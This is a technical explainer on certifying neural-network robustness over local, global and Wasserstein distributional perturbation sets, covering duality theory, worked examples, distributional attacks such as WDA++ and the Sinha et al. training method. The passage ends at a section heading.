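# Certifying neural network predictions over Wasserstein balls of data distributions, and why certification over all inputs stays small

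## Three kinds of guarantee: one input, all inputs, all nearby distributions

A robustness certificate is a computed bound on how badly a machine-learning model can perform, with a proof that the bound holds for every case in a stated set. Researchers began to build certificates for neural networks after finding that tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can change a network's answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a classifier mistake a red traffic light for a green one. Testing cannot rule out such inputs because there are too many to try. A certificate can, but only within its stated set. That set may contain all inputs near a given one, every input the model could ever receive, or every data distribution close to the observed data.

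### Networks, attacks and certificates

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A loss ℓ measures how wrong the scores are when the true label is y. With two classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the true class's score minus the other's. This loss is close to zero when the true class scores much higher than the other and large when it scores much lower. Below, z = (x, y) stands for a labelled data point and ℓ(z) for the model's loss on it.

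Many of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies the ReLU to each sum. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example small enough to compute by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers and two scores:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

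b₁ = ReLU(a₁ + 3a₂), b₂ = ReLU(−a₁ + 2a₂)

s₁ = b₁, s₂ = −2b₁ − b₂

At the input (1, 0), the hidden values are a = (1, 1) and b = (4, 1), the scores are 4 and −9, and the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 13.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, limited in size and chosen to make the model fail. The limit is usually set by a norm, so the new input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Suppose class 1 is correct and each coordinate of (1, 0) may shift by up to 0.5. An attack searches this square for a bad input. An attack that tries (0.5, 0) finds a margin of 6.5 and a loss of about 0.0015. The true worst point is the corner (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 3 and the loss is about 0.049. Bounding each unit separately gives a crude certificate. Both a₁ and a₂ lie between 0 and 2, so b₁ and b₂ are at least 0. The margin 3b₁ + b₂ is therefore at least 0, and the loss is at most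 log 2, about 0.69.

The true worst case, 0.049, sits between the two results, and it has to. An attack exhibits a loss that some permitted input really attains, so the worst case is at least that large. A certificate covers the inputs nobody tried as well, so the worst case is at most the certified value. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. (They speak of robustness where this text speaks of loss, which swaps over- and under-estimates.)

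A verifier, the program that computes certificates, is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three answers a verifier can return, which are robustness proved, counterexample found, and inconclusive. Proof requires a strictly positive lower bound on the margin. The unit-by-unit calculation above gives a bound of exactly 0, so its result is inconclusive even though the network is safe on the whole square. For shifts of up to ε, the calculation proves a margin of 12(1 − 2ε), which is positive only while ε is below 0.5. The network keeps its answer for every ε below 1;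 at ε = 1 the square reaches the point (0, 0), where the two scores tie. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and here it certifies only half of the true radius. A complete verifier would certify all of it, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

The proofs are sound for a mathematical function with real-valued weights and exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes this theoretical network from the deployed one, which rounds its numbers at every step. A proof about the theoretical network does not automatically hold for the deployed one.

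### The worst case over three different sets

The three guarantees bound the same quantity, the rise in loss when data move. Let z be a data point, z′ the point it moves to, and d(z, z′) the distance between them. Write E for an average and sup for the worst case (strictly, the least upper bound). Then the three worst cases are:

Local: sup of E[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)], where z is one given data point and d(z, z′) ≤ ε.

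Global: sup of E[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)], where z is any single point in the whole domain and d(z, z′) ≤ ε.

Distributional: sup of E[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)], where z follows the observed data and (E[d(z, z′)ᵖ])^(1/p) ≤ ρ.

The average over a single pair of points is the value itself, so only the permitted set changes from line to line. The radius ε limits each move, while ρ limits an average of moves. The exponent p ≥ 1 sets how heavily that average weighs long moves.

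Papers on the local guarantee mostly report a yes or no for each input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires every point in the ball to receive the same class as its centre. Kwiatkowska and Zhang require every point to receive the true label, so a misclassified input never counts as robust. Both versions concern one input, so the certificate for (1, 0) in the small network does not apply to (−1, 0), where every hidden unit outputs zero and the two classes tie.

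The global guarantee covers every input, but it can't require that the class never change under a small perturbation. On a connected domain, any classifier that uses more than one class assigns different classes to some inputs that are arbitrarily close together. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses two parameters, ε and δ, over a box that gives each input coordinate a lower and an upper limit. Such a pair usually means that any two inputs at most ε apart must have outputs at most δ apart. This condition needs no labels, which helps because most points in a box of pixel values are not recognizable images. Another version, confidence-based global robustness, applies only where the network is confident. In both versions, the verifier has to compare two runs of the network on inputs that it does not know in advance. *Differential Zonotopes for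 Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) attributes the much greater computation needed for global checks than for local ones to this comparison, known in program verification as a "two-safety" property.

The distributional guarantee concerns average loss. Adding the average loss on the observed data to the distributional worst case above gives the highest average loss under any distribution within distance ρ of the data. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) computes an upper bound on this number for neural networks. The bound does not guarantee anything about individual inputs. A small share of the data may fall on inputs where the model fails outright, and the certificate still holds as long as the average loss stays below the bound.

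### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

The empirical distribution Pₙ represents the observed data by giving each of the n data points weight 1/n. Measuring how far another distribution Q lies from Pₙ requires a plan for turning one into the other, called a coupling. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) compares the two distributions to piles of sand. A coupling lists how much sand to carry from each origin to each destination, so that the moves use up the first pile exactly and build the second exactly. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which, taken separately, z follows Pₙ and z′ follows Q. It may split the weight of one data point between several destinations.

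The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

Wₚ(Q, Pₙ) = inf over couplings of (E[d(z, z′)ᵖ])^(1/p)

where inf, the counterpart of sup, means the greatest lower bound. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is the set of all Q with Wₚ(Q, Pₙ) ≤ ρ.

Take two data points on a line, at 0 and 10, each with weight ½, and let Q put weight ½ at 1 and ½ at 13. A coupling has one free number t, the weight that goes from 0 to 1. The remaining ½ − t at 0 must then go to 13, which forces ½ − t to go from 10 to 1 and t from 10 to 13. For p = 1 the cost is

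t·1 + (½ − t)·13 + (½ − t)·9 + t·3 = 11 − 18t,

which is smallest at t = ½. So 0 moves to 1, 10 moves to 13, and W₁ = 2, the mean of the moves 1 and 3. For p = 2 the same plan is cheapest, and W₂ is the square root of (1 + 9)/2, about 2.24.

As p grows, long moves count for more, and in the limit only the longest one counts. W∞ is the smallest number such that some coupling moves no sand further than that (apart from an amount of total weight zero). In the example it is 3. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the distance never falls as p rises, so at a fixed radius the balls shrink. With ρ = 2, Q belongs to the ball of order 1 but not to those of order 2 or ∞. The distances can differ widely. For example, moving one hundredth of the weight a distance of 200 and leaving the rest in place gives W₁ = 2, W₂ = 20 and W∞ = 200.

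Radii from different papers need converting to a common convention before they can be compared. Sinha and colleagues typically use squared distance as the cost and do not take the root at the end, so Q is at distance 5 from the data in their convention and √5 in the one used here.

The case p = ∞ links the distributional guarantee to the local one. If no probability mass may move further than ρ, the limit applies to each data point separately, and moving one point less does not let another move further. The worst distribution is then reached by moving every point to the worst place within its own ball, so the worst average loss equals the mean of the local worst-case losses with ε = ρ. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states this equality as a lemma. For general distributions, the pointwise worst-case loss may not be a function that can be averaged, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*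 (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives conditions under which the two definitions agree.

For finite p, the limit on movement is shared across all points. An adversary can leave well-defended points alone and move fragile ones further, so the worst case over the ball is at least the mean of the local worst cases at the same radius, and often larger. A data set in which an attacker has moved every point by at most ρ lies in the ball, and *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses this to turn a bound over the ball into a bound on average loss under attack. A bound on average loss under attack does not, however, give a bound over the ball, which matters when interpreting experiments. In *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) observe that standard attacks move each point within a fixed radius and so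 explore only the ball of order ∞, while most of the certificates they are compared with cover the larger ball of order 1. Part of any gap between the attack results and the certified bound comes from this mismatch, not from looseness in the certificate.

### What the ball contains, and what it leaves out

There are other measures of difference between distributions, and some are easier to handle. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio between Q's probabilities and those of the reference distribution. That ratio is infinite wherever Q has weight and the reference has none, so any Q at finite divergence from an empirical distribution can only reweight the n observed points. With data at 0 and 10, a Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius contains only distributions on 0 and 10. It excludes the distribution on 1 and 13, and even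 one on 0.001 and 10. *Ambiguity set and learning via Bregman and Wasserstein* (2017) notes that the ball also excludes every continuous distribution, crediting the point to Esfahani and Kuhn. If the data come from a continuous source, the ball therefore excludes the distribution that produced them.

A Wasserstein ball of positive radius includes distributions that give weight to inputs no one has observed, provided those inputs lie near the data or carry little weight. Sinha and colleagues call this, with some qualification, "robustness to unseen data". A defence against adversarial perturbations needs this robustness because a perturbed image is almost never in the data set.

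Exchanging the two arguments of the Kullback-Leibler divergence allows distributions that put weight on new inputs. Kuhn and colleagues treat the resulting set separately, as the likelihood ball. But the divergence doesn't depend on how far the new inputs are from the data. Moving a tenth of every data point's weight to one new point gives a divergence of −log 0.9, about 0.105, whether that point is at 11 or at 11 million. If the loss grows without limit, the worst case over such a ball is therefore infinite.

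The order p also affects whether a ball around a finite sample can contain the true distribution. If that distribution has unbounded support, meaning that it gives some probability to inputs arbitrarily far out, then for any radius ρ some of its weight lies further than ρ from every data point. No ball of order ∞ can then contain it, a limitation that *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) reports from earlier work. Balls of finite order p can contain it if its tails are light enough for the average p-th power of the distance moved to be finite.

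What counts as near depends on the ground cost, the distance d between two single data points on which everything above rests. A data point includes its label, and if labels could change cheaply, the adversary's best move would be to leave the image of a cat untouched and relabel it "dog". Most work on classifiers blocks this by making the change infinitely expensive. Le and colleagues use

d((x′, y′), (x, y)) = ‖x′ − x‖ if y′ = y, and ∞ otherwise,

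and Sinha and colleagues do the same with their own cost on the inputs. The device is flexible. Sinha and colleagues point out that an infinite cost outside a small patch of an image confines the adversary to that patch.

The rule assumes that a perturbed input keeps its original label, which is reasonable for a faint change to a photograph but much less so at a large radius. Moving weight from one label to another also has infinite transport cost, so every distribution in the ball has the same class proportions as the data. A hospital that certifies a diagnostic model this way therefore has no guarantee for a season in which the disease becomes twice as common, even if every scan looks just like those in the sample.

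## From a ball of distributions to one problem per data point

A Wasserstein ball of positive radius contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can certify a model by checking each one. A duality theorem from optimization makes the calculation manageable by replacing the search over distributions with n separate searches, one around each data point, that all share a single number λ.

### The duality theorem

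Let z₁, …, zₙ be the data points, and let the order p be finite. For a ball of radius ρ > 0 around the empirical distribution Pₙ,

sup { E[ℓ(z)] : z follows Q, Wₚ(Q, Pₙ) ≤ ρ } = min over λ ≥ 0 of h(λ),

where h(λ) = λρᵖ + (1/n) Σᵢ sup_z [ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ].

The left side is the worst average loss over the ball, which a distributional certificate has to bound. On the right, an adversary may move each data point zᵢ to any point z to maximize the loss ℓ(z) minus a penalty, the multiplier λ times d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ. If the ground cost forbids label changes, z must keep the label of zᵢ. This problem allows moves of any length, subject to the penalty, whereas a local certificate limits their length to ε.

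Let Lᵢ(r) be the highest loss within distance r of zᵢ, which is what a local certificate bounds. The supremum of the penalized loss for zᵢ equals the supremum of Lᵢ(r) − λrᵖ over r ≥ 0. Upper bounds on Lᵢ(r) for every r therefore give an upper bound for the whole Wasserstein ball.

Half of the theorem, the statement that the left side is at most h(λ), takes only a few lines to prove. Fix any λ ≥ 0 and write φ(zᵢ) for the supremum in the i-th problem. By the definition of a supremum, every z satisfies

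ℓ(z) ≤ φ(zᵢ) + λ d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ.

Now take any Q in the ball, together with the cheapest coupling between Q and Pₙ, and average this inequality over the pairs (zᵢ, z) in the coupling:

E[ℓ(z)] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) + λ E[d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) + λρᵖ = h(λ).

The last step holds because Q lies in the ball, so the average of d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ is at most ρᵖ.

The argument needs no convexity or smoothness, and it works for every λ, so a poor choice of λ makes the certificate loose but still valid. Underestimating a supremum, however, can make the certificate false. If the program searches for the best z by gradient ascent and gets stuck at a local maximum, its value for φ(zᵢ) is too low, and the resulting "bound" may lie below the true worst case. A certificate therefore needs either the exact supremum or an upper bound on it, and computing one of these is nearly all the work for a neural network.

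### Why the best λ loses nothing

The other half of the theorem is that the smallest h(λ) equals the worst case exactly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved this for balls of order 1 around an empirical distribution, with data in a convex set. Two papers in 2016 proved it more generally. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, covered every finite order p ≥ 1 and any distribution at the centre. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, also allowed transport costs that are not powers of a distance.

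Gao and Kleywegt's proof is constructive and shows what the worst distribution looks like. Raising λ slightly increases the first term of h at the rate ρᵖ and lowers the second at a rate equal to the average of d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ over the adversary's best moves. At the minimum of h the two rates balance. If each data point has a single best move, this average is therefore exactly ρᵖ (or at most ρᵖ, if the minimum is at λ = 0), so the moved points form a distribution inside the ball with average loss h(λ). If some points have several equally good moves, the average may be below ρᵖ for the shorter moves and above it for the longer ones. The adversary then mixes them so that the average is exactly ρᵖ. The proof handles separately the case in which the best moves go to infinity.

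Both 2016 proofs assume that the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never drops suddenly at a limit point. For the error rate, this means counting a tie on the decision boundary as an error. Gao and Kleywegt show that the worst-case probability is the same whether or not the boundary is included. Blanchet and Murthy suspect that the other proof also assumes, without saying so, that closed balls are compact. This is false in spaces of functions but true for the finite lists of numbers that networks take as input.

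Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give an elementary proof of the duality result for any loss that satisfies certain measurability conditions, and extend the result to balls of order ∞. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) states a version for several simultaneous budgets, with costs that may be infinite. Kuhn and colleagues survey the wider field.

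Both sides of the equality can be infinite, in which case it gives no useful number. For example, put a single data point at 0, let the loss be z², and take p = 1. Moving a share s of the weight to ρ/s gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance exactly ρ, with an average loss of ρ²/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks. Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, prove that the worst case is finite exactly when the loss grows no faster than the p-th power of the distance, provided that the central distribution has a finite p-th moment, as every empirical distribution does. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network meets this condition for every p ≥ 1, because the network's scores grow at most linearly and so does the loss.

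### Two points and a small budget

The loss is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right, so the average loss is the error rate. Two data points have weight ½ each, and the model classifies both correctly. It misclassifies the first after a move of 1 and the second only after a move of 4. The radius is ρ = 0.25.

Each point has two sensible options. Staying in place gains nothing, and moving to the nearest error, at distance rᵢ, gains 1 − λrᵢᵖ. The supremum is therefore max(0, 1 − λrᵢᵖ), the formula that Blanchet and Murthy derive for worst-case probabilities. For p = 1,

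h(λ) = 0.25λ + ½ max(0, 1 − λ) + ½ max(0, 1 − 4λ).

This function falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.4375 at λ = ¼ and 0.25 at λ = 1, then rises to 0.5 at λ = 2. Each value is a valid upper bound on the error rate, and the smallest, 0.25, is the true worst case.

An adversary who has to move each data point whole cannot reach an error rate of 0.25. Moving the first point has a transport cost of ½ · 1 = 0.5, twice the budget, and moving the second has a transport cost of ½ · 4 = 2, so the error rate stays at zero. If splitting is allowed, the adversary can send half of the first point's weight, a quarter of the total, across the boundary. This has a transport cost of 0.25 · 1 = 0.25 and raises the error rate to 0.25. The split is possible because λ = 1 is the value at which moving the first point and leaving it in place give the same penalized loss.

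For p = 2 the budget is ρ² = 0.0625, and moving weight a distance of 1 still uses 1 unit of budget per unit of weight. The adversary can move only 0.0625 of the total weight, one eighth of the first point's weight, so the worst error is 0.0625. The formula gives the same value, again at λ = 1. For p = ∞ no weight may move further than 0.25, so neither point can reach an error and the worst error is 0.

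These three numbers fall because, at a fixed radius, each ball contains the balls of higher order. So a certificate for order 1 also holds for all higher orders, and an attack within the ball of order ∞ is also valid for all lower orders.

The optimal λ also changes with the budget. At ρ = 1 and p = 1, the adversary can use 0.5 of the budget to move the whole first point and the other 0.5 to move an eighth of the total weight from the second point. The worst error is 0.625, and the minimum of h lies at λ = ¼. An extra unit of budget now adds only a quarter as much error as before, because the adversary has already used the nearest errors. Gao and Kleywegt show that this greedy order, nearest errors first, is optimal for any number of points when the loss is the error rate.

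With many points, the greedy rule simplifies. Blanchet and Murthy prove that if no single distance has a noticeable share of the weight, the worst error over the ball equals the share of the data within some distance u of an error, where u is set so that moving all of those points to their nearest error uses up the budget ρᵖ. Suppose the distances to the nearest error are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let ρ = 0.02. For p = ∞, the worst error is 2%. For p = 1, moving every point within u of an error uses u²/2, which equals 0.02 at u = 0.2, so the worst error is 20%. For p = 2, the same move uses u³/3, which equals ρ² = 0.0004 at u ≈ 0.11, so the worst error is about 11%. In this example, a guarantee over the ball of order 1 is as demanding as a local guarantee at ten times the radius.

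The true distances are hard to compute, but verifiers give lower bounds on them and attacks give upper bounds. A verifier proves that no error lies closer than some certified distance, so allocating the budget greedily with certified distances gives a sound upper bound on the worst-case error rate. This bound may be loose because the certified distances may be too short. If a verifier could certify only 0.5 instead of 1 for the first of the two points, the bound at ρ = 0.25 and p = 1 would double to 0.5. An attack finds an actual error, though perhaps not the nearest, so allocating the budget greedily with attack distances gives a distribution inside the ball, whose error rate is a lower bound on the worst case.

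### At most n + 1 atoms

An atom is a single location that carries positive weight. The empirical distribution has at most n atoms, while other distributions in the ball may have any number or spread their weight continuously. Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most n + 1 atoms. It sends all the weight of each of n − 1 data points to a single location, which may be where the point already was, and splits the weight of the remaining point between at most two locations.

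This follows from a counting argument. By the constructive proof, the adversary needs at most two candidate places for each data point, one near and one far, so it only has to choose what fraction of each point to send to the far place. The total loss and the total transport cost are both linear in these fractions, and the budget imposes only one joint constraint on them. Such a linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted set, where at most one fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1. Yue and colleagues reach the same number by counting the constraints of a linear program over couplings.

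The example with ρ = 0.25 and p = 1 shows that the bound is tight. The second point must stay where it is, because the transport penalty for moving it to the only error it can reach exceeds the gain in error. Half of the first point's weight must stay and the other half must move, so every worst-case distribution has at least three atoms for two data points.

A worst-case distribution does not always exist, as one of Gao and Kleywegt's examples shows. The only data point is at 0, the possible values are all z ≥ 0, the loss is max(0, z − a) with a > 0, and p = 1. Take a = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Moving a tenth of the weight to 5 uses the whole budget and gives an average loss of 0.4. Moving a hundredth to 50 also uses the whole budget and gives 0.49. The supremum is 0.5, but no distribution attains it, because a move of length t always increases the loss by less than t. Cross-entropy can behave in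 the same way. When the score is linear in the input, the slope of the loss approaches a limit far out but never reaches it, so for p = 1 the adversary always does better by moving less weight further.

Gao and Kleywegt's exact condition for a worst-case distribution to exist involves the minimizing λ, which makes it awkward to check in advance. Yue and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition, that the loss grows no faster than the distance raised to some power less than p. The error rate always meets this condition because it never exceeds 1, and the cross-entropy of a ReLU network meets it for p > 1. For p = 1, existence is in doubt only if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values are bounded, and Yue and colleagues note that this difficulty does not arise on a bounded domain. The duality theorem holds whether or not a worst-case distribution exists, so certificates remain valid.

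Splitting also matters much less as the data set grows. Gao and Kleywegt consider an adversary who replaces each of the n data points by K copies of equal weight and moves every copy whole. For the error rate, as long as the budget is too small to turn all the data into errors, this adversary falls short of the true worst case by at most 1/(nK). In the two-point example, two copies of each point close the gap completely. With 10,000 data points and no copying (K = 1), the shortfall is at most 0.01 percentage points. Classification losses are rarely concave, but when the loss is concave and the domain is convex, splitting doesn't help even with one data point, because moving all the weight to the average of the two places gives at least as much loss and uses no more of the budget.

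### Attacks that share out the budget

An attacker can use the same structure to search a Wasserstein ball. Le and colleagues, whose paper also derives upper bounds from Lipschitz constants, propose two methods for doing this. The simpler one, the Wasserstein Distributional Attack (WDA), leaves a share 1 − 1/κ of each data point's weight in place and moves the rest by up to κ^(1/p)·ρ, which keeps the new distribution inside the ball. With κ = 1, WDA is an ordinary attack on individual inputs. With κ = 2 and p = 1, half of each image's weight can move twice as far as it could with κ = 1. To find the adversarial image, WDA takes steps that raise the score of a rival class relative to the true one. It tries all rival classes for the first ten steps, then continues with the most promising one.

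Equal splitting wastes budget on points that are hard to attack. In the two-point example, WDA produces no errors with κ = 2, because neither point can be misclassified within a distance of 0.5. Its best choice, κ = 4, moves a quarter of the first point's mass across the boundary and produces an error rate of 0.125, half the maximum possible.

The second method, WDA++, follows the greedy rule. It moves each correctly classified image in steps toward a rival class, with no limit on distance, until the prediction changes. A binary search between the last two steps then locates the boundary more precisely, which gives an estimated flip distance dᵢ. WDA++ then moves the images in increasing order of dᵢ, using dᵢᵖ/n of the budget ρᵖ for each, until the budget runs out. It may move only part of the last image's weight.

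Le and colleagues tested both methods on image classifiers trained to withstand attacks. One test set was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The strongest classifier on it was WRN-94-16, a wide residual network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. The radius was 8/255, measured by the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Two attacks by other groups serve as comparisons. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, combines four attacks on individual inputs. W-PGD, by Bai and colleagues (2023), divides the budget unevenly among points but does not split them.

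| Order of the ball | Attack | Accuracy of WRN-94-16 |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | none | 93.68% |
| ∞ | AutoAttack | 73.71% |
| ∞ | WDA, κ = 1 | 74.05% |
| 2 | WDA, κ = 2 | 77.09% |
| 2 | W-PGD | 58.71% |
| 2 | WDA++ | 46.46% |
| 1 | WDA, κ = 2 | 65.25% |
| 1 | WDA++ | 32.90% |

Accuracy under WDA is higher with κ = 2 (77.09%) than with κ = 1 (74.05%), even though the ball of order 2 is larger, because half of the weight stays where it was and the model still classifies most of it correctly. WDA++ gets its advantage from moving some images much further than others. Le and colleagues emphasize that their attacks can place weight on 2n points where earlier ones used n, but this can't explain the strength of WDA++, which splits at most one image in the whole test set.

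The flip distances are estimates from an attack, so the true worst-case accuracy over the ball of order 1 is at most 32.90%. However, the published pseudocode has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Unless the code adds one, some adversarial points may not be valid images, and the worst-case accuracy over distributions of valid images could be higher.

### Overestimated robustness, or a larger threat

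AutoAttack is meant to measure robustness within the ball of order ∞. The strongest combination that Le and colleagues tried within that ball, which includes WDA, lowers the accuracy from 73.71% to 73.54%. Almost all of the drop to 32.90% comes from giving the adversary more freedom. For the threat AutoAttack is meant to measure, their results therefore do not support their conclusion that current benchmarks "significantly overestimate robustness" because they search only the ball of order ∞.

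AutoAttack turns about 20% of the images into errors, changing each by at most 8/255. Averaged over the whole data set, these changes come to at most 1.6/255, so an adversary limited only to an average change of 8/255 could make all of them and still have four fifths of its budget left. WDA++ turns about 61% of the images into errors. If only those images change, the same budget allows them an average change of about 13/255.

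Whether such an adversary is realistic depends on the application. The limit of 8/255 usually represents a change too small to notice in any single image. Leaving one photograph untouched doesn't make a larger change to another less visible, so order ∞ is the right choice for this purpose and 73.71% is the relevant figure. But if fog or a dirty lens affects a few photographs badly and most hardly at all, a limit on the average change describes the shift better, although there is no reason to think 8/255 would be the appropriate radius.

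The criticism is stronger when certificates of order 1 are compared with attacks of order ∞. A certificate that guaranteed 30% accuracy over the ball of order 1 would look very loose next to the 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it would be within three percentage points of the 32.90% under WDA++.

The order of the ball can reverse a comparison between models. WRN-28-10, a smaller network by Xu and colleagues (2023), scores 63.89% under AutoAttack, about ten percentage points below WRN-94-16. Under WDA++ with order 1, it scores 36.27%, about three points above WRN-94-16. The ranking can change because AutoAttack's score depends on how many images have an error within 8/255, whereas the order-1 score also depends on how far the remaining images are from an error.

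## Certificates for smooth losses and small radii

Gradient ascent on the penalized losses in the dual formula can stop at a local maximum and so produce a false certificate. Sinha and colleagues showed that this cannot happen if the loss is smooth and the multiplier λ is large enough, because the penalized loss then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. Earlier methods could turn the worst case over a Wasserstein ball into an ordinary training problem only for a limited class of convex losses. Their 2017 paper gave the first distributional certificate for deep networks, but in practice it is limited to small radii.

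### Fixing λ instead of ρ

The ball here has order 2, with Euclidean distance between inputs and infinite distance between points with different labels. As before, φ(zᵢ) is the supremum of the penalized loss, here ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)². Sinha and colleagues call φ the robust surrogate. The λ that gives the tightest bound falls as the radius ρ grows. When λ is small, the penalty is too weak to smooth out most of the bumps in the network's loss, so the supremum is hard to find. Sinha and colleagues therefore fix λ at a value that makes the search easy, rather than choosing ρ, and train the network to minimize the mean of φ. The radius is then calculated from how far the adversary moves the data at that λ.

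A second derivative explains why a large λ helps. A loss is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Along any straight line through the input space, the second derivative of such a loss is at most L, and the penalty −λd² contributes −2λ. Their sum is at most L − 2λ, which is negative everywhere once λ > L/2. The penalized loss is then strongly concave: it curves downward at a rate of at least 2λ − L in every direction. It has one maximum and no other flat point, and with a suitable step size each step of gradient ascent shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed factor. (Sinha and colleagues require λ > L because they assume only that the transport cost has curvature of at least 1. Squared distance has curvature 2.)

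As an example, suppose the loss is z²/2, the only data point is 1, and λ = 1. Then L = 1, so the condition holds. The penalized loss is z²/2 − (z − 1)², with slope 2 − z, so the adversary moves to z = 2 and φ = 2 − 1 = 1. Gradient ascent with step size 0.5 starts at 1 and passes through 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the distance to 2 with each step.

After those three steps the penalized loss is about 0.992, slightly below the true supremum of 1, so a certificate built on 0.992 would be false. Strong concavity guarantees that the shortfall is at most the squared length of the gradient divided by 2(2λ − L), and adding this bound corrects the error. At 1.875 the gradient is 0.125, so the bound is 0.125²/2, about 0.008, and adding it gives 1.

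### The training algorithm

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example z₀ and hold the network's weights fixed.
2. Starting at z₀, take several gradient steps in the input to increase ℓ(z) − λ d(z, z₀)². Call the end point ẑ.
3. Hold ẑ fixed and take one gradient step in the weights to reduce the loss at ẑ.

The last step works because the gradient of φ with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the maximizing input. The equality holds because the penalty does not involve the weights, and a small shift in the input near a maximum barely changes the penalized loss.

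Standard adversarial training differs mainly in the second step, where it lets every example move up to the same distance ε and projects back any that go further. A penalty sets no common limit, so an example moves further when the added loss outweighs the added penalty. Sinha and colleagues report that their method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

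They also prove a convergence result for losses that are not convex in the weights. After T updates, the average squared gradient of the training objective is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a term proportional to the error left in step 2. More updates don't reduce the second term. This means training approaches a flat region of the objective, which need not contain the best network. The certificate holds for any weights, so it doesn't depend on this result, and training only makes the certified number smaller.

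### The certificate and the radius at which it is exact

For a fixed λ, the dual formula gives the certificate

λρ² + (1/n) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ).

Sinha and colleagues take no root, so their ρ is ρ² here. As a function of ρ², the certificate is a straight line with slope λ. The true worst case is a concave curve, because at each radius it equals the lowest of all these lines. The line for a given λ touches the curve at

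ρ̂² = (1/n) Σᵢ d(zᵢ*, zᵢ)²,

where zᵢ* is the maximizing input for zᵢ. At that radius the moved points use exactly the whole budget, so the certificate is exact.

In the quadratic example, the adversary moves a distance of 1, so ρ̂² = 1. The certificate at this radius is 1 + 1 = 2, which equals the loss at z = 2. The true worst case for this loss is (1 + ρ)²/2 at any radius ρ, so the certificate can be compared with it at other radii.

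| ρ² | True worst case | Certificate, λ = 1 | Certificate, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.75 |

At ρ² = 0.25, the certificate with λ = 1 is 1.25, but the true worst case is 1.125. With λ = 1.5, the adversary moves only to 1.5 and φ falls to 0.75, so the certificate is 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125, which is exact. To get a guarantee at a particular radius, one can therefore recompute φ on the trained network for several values of λ and keep the lowest bound, as long as each λ exceeds L/2.

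With a quadratic loss, every radius has a suitable λ above L/2 because the slope of the loss grows without limit. At the peak of the penalized loss, the slope of the loss equals 2λ times the distance moved, so if the slope never exceeds G, no point moves further than G/(2λ). This distance is less than G/L when λ > L/2, so at any radius above G/L the certificate still holds but is loose. For the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−wz)) of a classifier with one input and weight w > 0, the slope is at most w and the curvature at most w²/4, so the limit is 4/w, which halves when the weight doubles.

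### Why the method needs smooth units

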